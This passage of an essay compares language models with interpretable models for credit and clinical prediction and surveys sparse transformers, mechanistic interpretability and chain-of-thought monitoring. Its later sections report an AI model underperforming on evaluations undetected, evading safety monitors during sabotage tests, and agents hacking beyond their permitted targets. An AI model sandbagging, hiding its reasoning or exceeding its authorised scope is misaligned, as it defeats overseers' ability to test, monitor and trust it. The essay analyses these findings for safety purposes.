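Cruz and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested ranked people by income better than logistic regression did, but were badly calibrated, with probabilities often far from the true frequencies. When GPT-4o mini had to choose between two answers, the probabilities it gave them were off by 24 points on average. When the researchers asked it to state a probability, the error fell to 5 points, compared with 3 for logistic regression and almost none for boosted trees. This change helped some other models less. Models tuned to follow instructions often gave probabilities near 0 or 1, even when they had only a few facts that were weakly related to income.

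A lender could correct the probabilities using past loans whose outcomes it knows. But a lender with several hundred such loans could also use them to train a points score, so it would need the language model less.

Two of the models also tended to underestimate black people's incomes. One scored black people an average of 17 points lower than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. Someone who found such a gap in a points-based scorecard could look for the line that produced it, but with a language model they could measure the gap without being able to read where it came from.

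Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), AlMarri, Marti and colleagues asked three small language models to predict loan defaults and to say whether each feature counted for or against an applicant. What the models said about the features often disagreed with their SHAP attributions. SHAP can mislead too, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the model's account was wrong. SHAP also took about 440 runs of the language model to explain one loan. The study describes its boosted trees as a "transparent and interpretable baseline", but that is true only in comparison with the language models.

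### Where language models do better

Language models have an advantage when the information is in text or there are few past cases. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on notes from patients' first 24 hours in hospital, DeepSeek-R1 predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.908. The best older language model, which had been trained further for the task, reached 0.880. On structured records, GPT-4o reached 0.860, while the best conventional model trained on very few examples reached 0.800.

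Some of the highest scores in that study are less impressive than they look. A language model identified which patients had died in hospital, with an AUC of 0.979, but it did so from discharge summaries, which cover the whole stay. Zhu and colleagues treat this task as document classification rather than forecasting.

Language models predicted readmission from the summaries well, with an AUC of up to 0.876, but five clinicians rated the best model's reasoning for accuracy and safety at an average of only 2.8 out of 5. A doctor who used that reasoning to decide when to overrule the model could easily overrule it in the wrong cases.

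A hospital can use a language model to read the notes without letting it make the prediction. Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, built such a system for children with suspected appendicitis:

1. A language model reads the note and fills in a table of symptoms, test results and ultrasound findings.
2. A program treats impossible values, such as a temperature of 50°C, as missing.
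3. Boosted trees predict the risk of appendicitis from the table.

For children from two German hospitals, this system did better overall than language models that made the diagnosis themselves, and it missed fewer cases. Shuffling the sentences in a note made the language models' own diagnoses much worse but had less effect on the combined system. However, a program and a language model had written the notes from tables, so extracting the facts was probably easier than it would be from a busy doctor's notes. The second step also can't catch a plausible mistake, such as a temperature of 37.2°C instead of 39.2°C.

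The last step could be interpretable. Doctors already use two points-based scores for appendicitis, and the system calculates both. Bateni and Abdolali say that trained models have often outperformed such scores. But an additive model might lose less accuracy than these scores do, and a doctor could then check both the extracted facts and the calculation.

This arrangement also takes less computation if the notes add nothing. The best language model setup at Weill Cornell used about 17,600 tokens and 1.4 seconds per patient, while the conventional models took about a thousandth of a second. About 24% of the summaries it wrote contained at least one medical claim that the records didn't support. Liu and colleagues recommend that hospitals first test how well a model does on their structured data alone. That order seems right for bail, credit and triage, and an additive model or points score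 should be among the first models tried.

### Training a language model that people can read

For tasks that no small model can do, the closest thing to Rudin's proposal is to build a language model whose workings people can follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on a small scale in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). A neural network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly one part affects another, and an ordinary language model has a weight for almost every possible connection. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

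The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One part detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another records which kind it was, and a later step copies that record to where the model outputs the closing mark.

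Gao and colleagues tested such circuits by freezing every part of the model outside the circuit at its average value, and the model could still do the task. When they froze the circuit instead, the model did much worse.

The researchers used one circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model closes two brackets if the average is above 0.15. A list within a list has two opening brackets, so after 10 tokens the average is 0.2 and the model correctly closes two. After 100 tokens the average is 0.02, and it wrongly closes only one. The real model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers found the fault by understanding the calculation, which is the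 kind of benefit Rudin expects from a readable model.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing for the same ability. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, a sparse one of equal ability would cost $10 billion to $100 billion at that rate. Making the models sparser made them easier to understand but worse at predicting text. Making them larger improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not yet go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits readable. They conclude that training a readable frontier model this way is infeasible.

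Even the small models can be understood only in part. Researchers took about a day to work out each of three circuits, and they had picked ones that looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. This brings a sparse model closer to what Lipton calls decomposable, but nobody could work through a whole prediction by hand.

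The best argument for this research is that it could help people understand other models. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which was released in 2020, and use them to learn which patterns to look for in frontier models. That would be useful only if large models solve problems in ways similar to the readable ones, and the evidence so far comes from small models.

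Designers could also extend the concept bottleneck to language models. The model would score a list of named concepts and choose its next word from those scores. Three questions can be enough for a readmission model, but no list is likely to cover everything people ask a general-purpose model. If the designers let other information bypass the list, readers won't know what that information contributes. If they don't, the model will probably become less capable or encode extra information in the scores that the concepts' names don't describe.

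Modular designs are meant to keep each function in its own part of the network. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) describes a method that penalises long connections during training. This makes networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance, but researchers have shown this only on small tasks. Seet and colleagues doubt that companies would accept worse performance for interpretability alone, and suggest designing chips that make such models cheaper to run.

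### Explaining an ordinary model from the inside

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the parts of an existing network to work out what it computes. This is much harder in an ordinary language model, where a single neuron often helps represent several unrelated concepts, than in a sparse one.

Mechanistic interpretability is still a kind of post hoc explanation, since it uses a separate method to explain a model after training. Rudin's main objection to such explanations is that they may match a model's predictions without describing how it makes them. Mechanistic researchers can test for this by changing the model's internal state. For example, if they think one part of the model records which kind of quotation mark opened a quotation, they can replace that part's value with its value from a text that used the other kind. If the model doesn't then close the quotation with the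 other kind of mark, their explanation is wrong or incomplete.

This answers a large part of her objection, but the objection still applies to some methods. To get readable circuits from ordinary models, researchers often replace a layer's tangled activity with a larger set of cleaner features and trace the connections between them. Gao and colleagues warn that the resulting circuits may partly reflect the replacement instead of the model. One such method needed circuits with thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain behaviour. Another has traced behaviour in commercial models, but it doesn't fully explain what determines which earlier words they use.

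Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model to match an ordinary one layer by layer. Because the sparse model is a surrogate, they tested it by intervention. They changed its record of which kind of quotation mark the text used and transferred that change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to end the text with the other kind. The procedure worked less well on a second task.

Whether a partial explanation is good enough depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. The nine connections explain how one small model ends quotations, even though the rest of the model remains unexplained. But a developer who finds a circuit that makes a model refuse to help with break-ins can't conclude that the model will always refuse, because another part of it might override the circuit when the request is in a different language. To rule this out by examining the model's internals,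 the developer would need to understand nearly all of them. Rudin's dilemma is that an explanation is either incomplete or as complicated as the model itself. This is a bigger problem for promises that a model will never do something than for explanations of what it did.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model uses these steps as it continues, so they are better evidence of how it reached its answer than an explanation it writes afterwards. People or other programs can also read the steps while the model works and stop it if they describe a harmful plan.

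But the model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra's reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to underperform in an evaluation, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

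OpenAI stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and it considers Astra better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But if the system that raises these flags relies partly on the written reasoning, some of the difference could come from Astra revealing less.

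How much of a model's reasoning people can read also depends on its design. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until people can't read any of the models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry-wide standard. A chain of thought can become less readable as a side effect of making a model more capable, which can't happen to a points score unless someone changes its form.

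### Testing the model and limiting its use

London's approach of judging a model by rigorous tests, without requiring anyone to understand it, seems to suit frontier models better than Rudin's. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) gives it some support. In that study, language models audited simulated clinical networks with up to 38,401 weights, and those that could run calculations did as well by experimenting without the weights as they did with them. But a clinical network has a fixed list of inputs, while a frontier model can receive any text, so testers can cover only a tiny fraction of what users might ask.

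After its agents hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI designed a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but zero failures don't prove that the rate is zero. A model that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all of 300 attempts. The next failure may also be of a different kind from the incident that prompted the test.

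Comparing AI models with drugs raises a new problem for frontier AI. OpenAI's tests show that Astra, when told to, can deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected. This doesn't mean it does so unprompted, but it makes a good or bad result weaker evidence than it would be for boosted trees, which give the same output for the same record whoever is testing them.

Limiting what a model may do is useful because it doesn't require understanding the model or testing for every failure. London wanted each medical model to have a list of approved tasks. A general-purpose model can't have a complete list, but a hospital can write its own. It might let the model extract facts from notes but not decide which patients to discharge.

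For some tasks, people can check the result instead of following the model's reasoning. Rudin and colleagues made a similar exception for outlining the heart on scans. A programmer can read and test code that a frontier model wrote, and a court could inspect a rule list that one proposed. Checking works less well when a model acts by itself, because it may delete files or send money before anyone checks. The company using it can then withhold access to files and accounts the model doesn't need, and require a person to approve any action that would be hard to undo.
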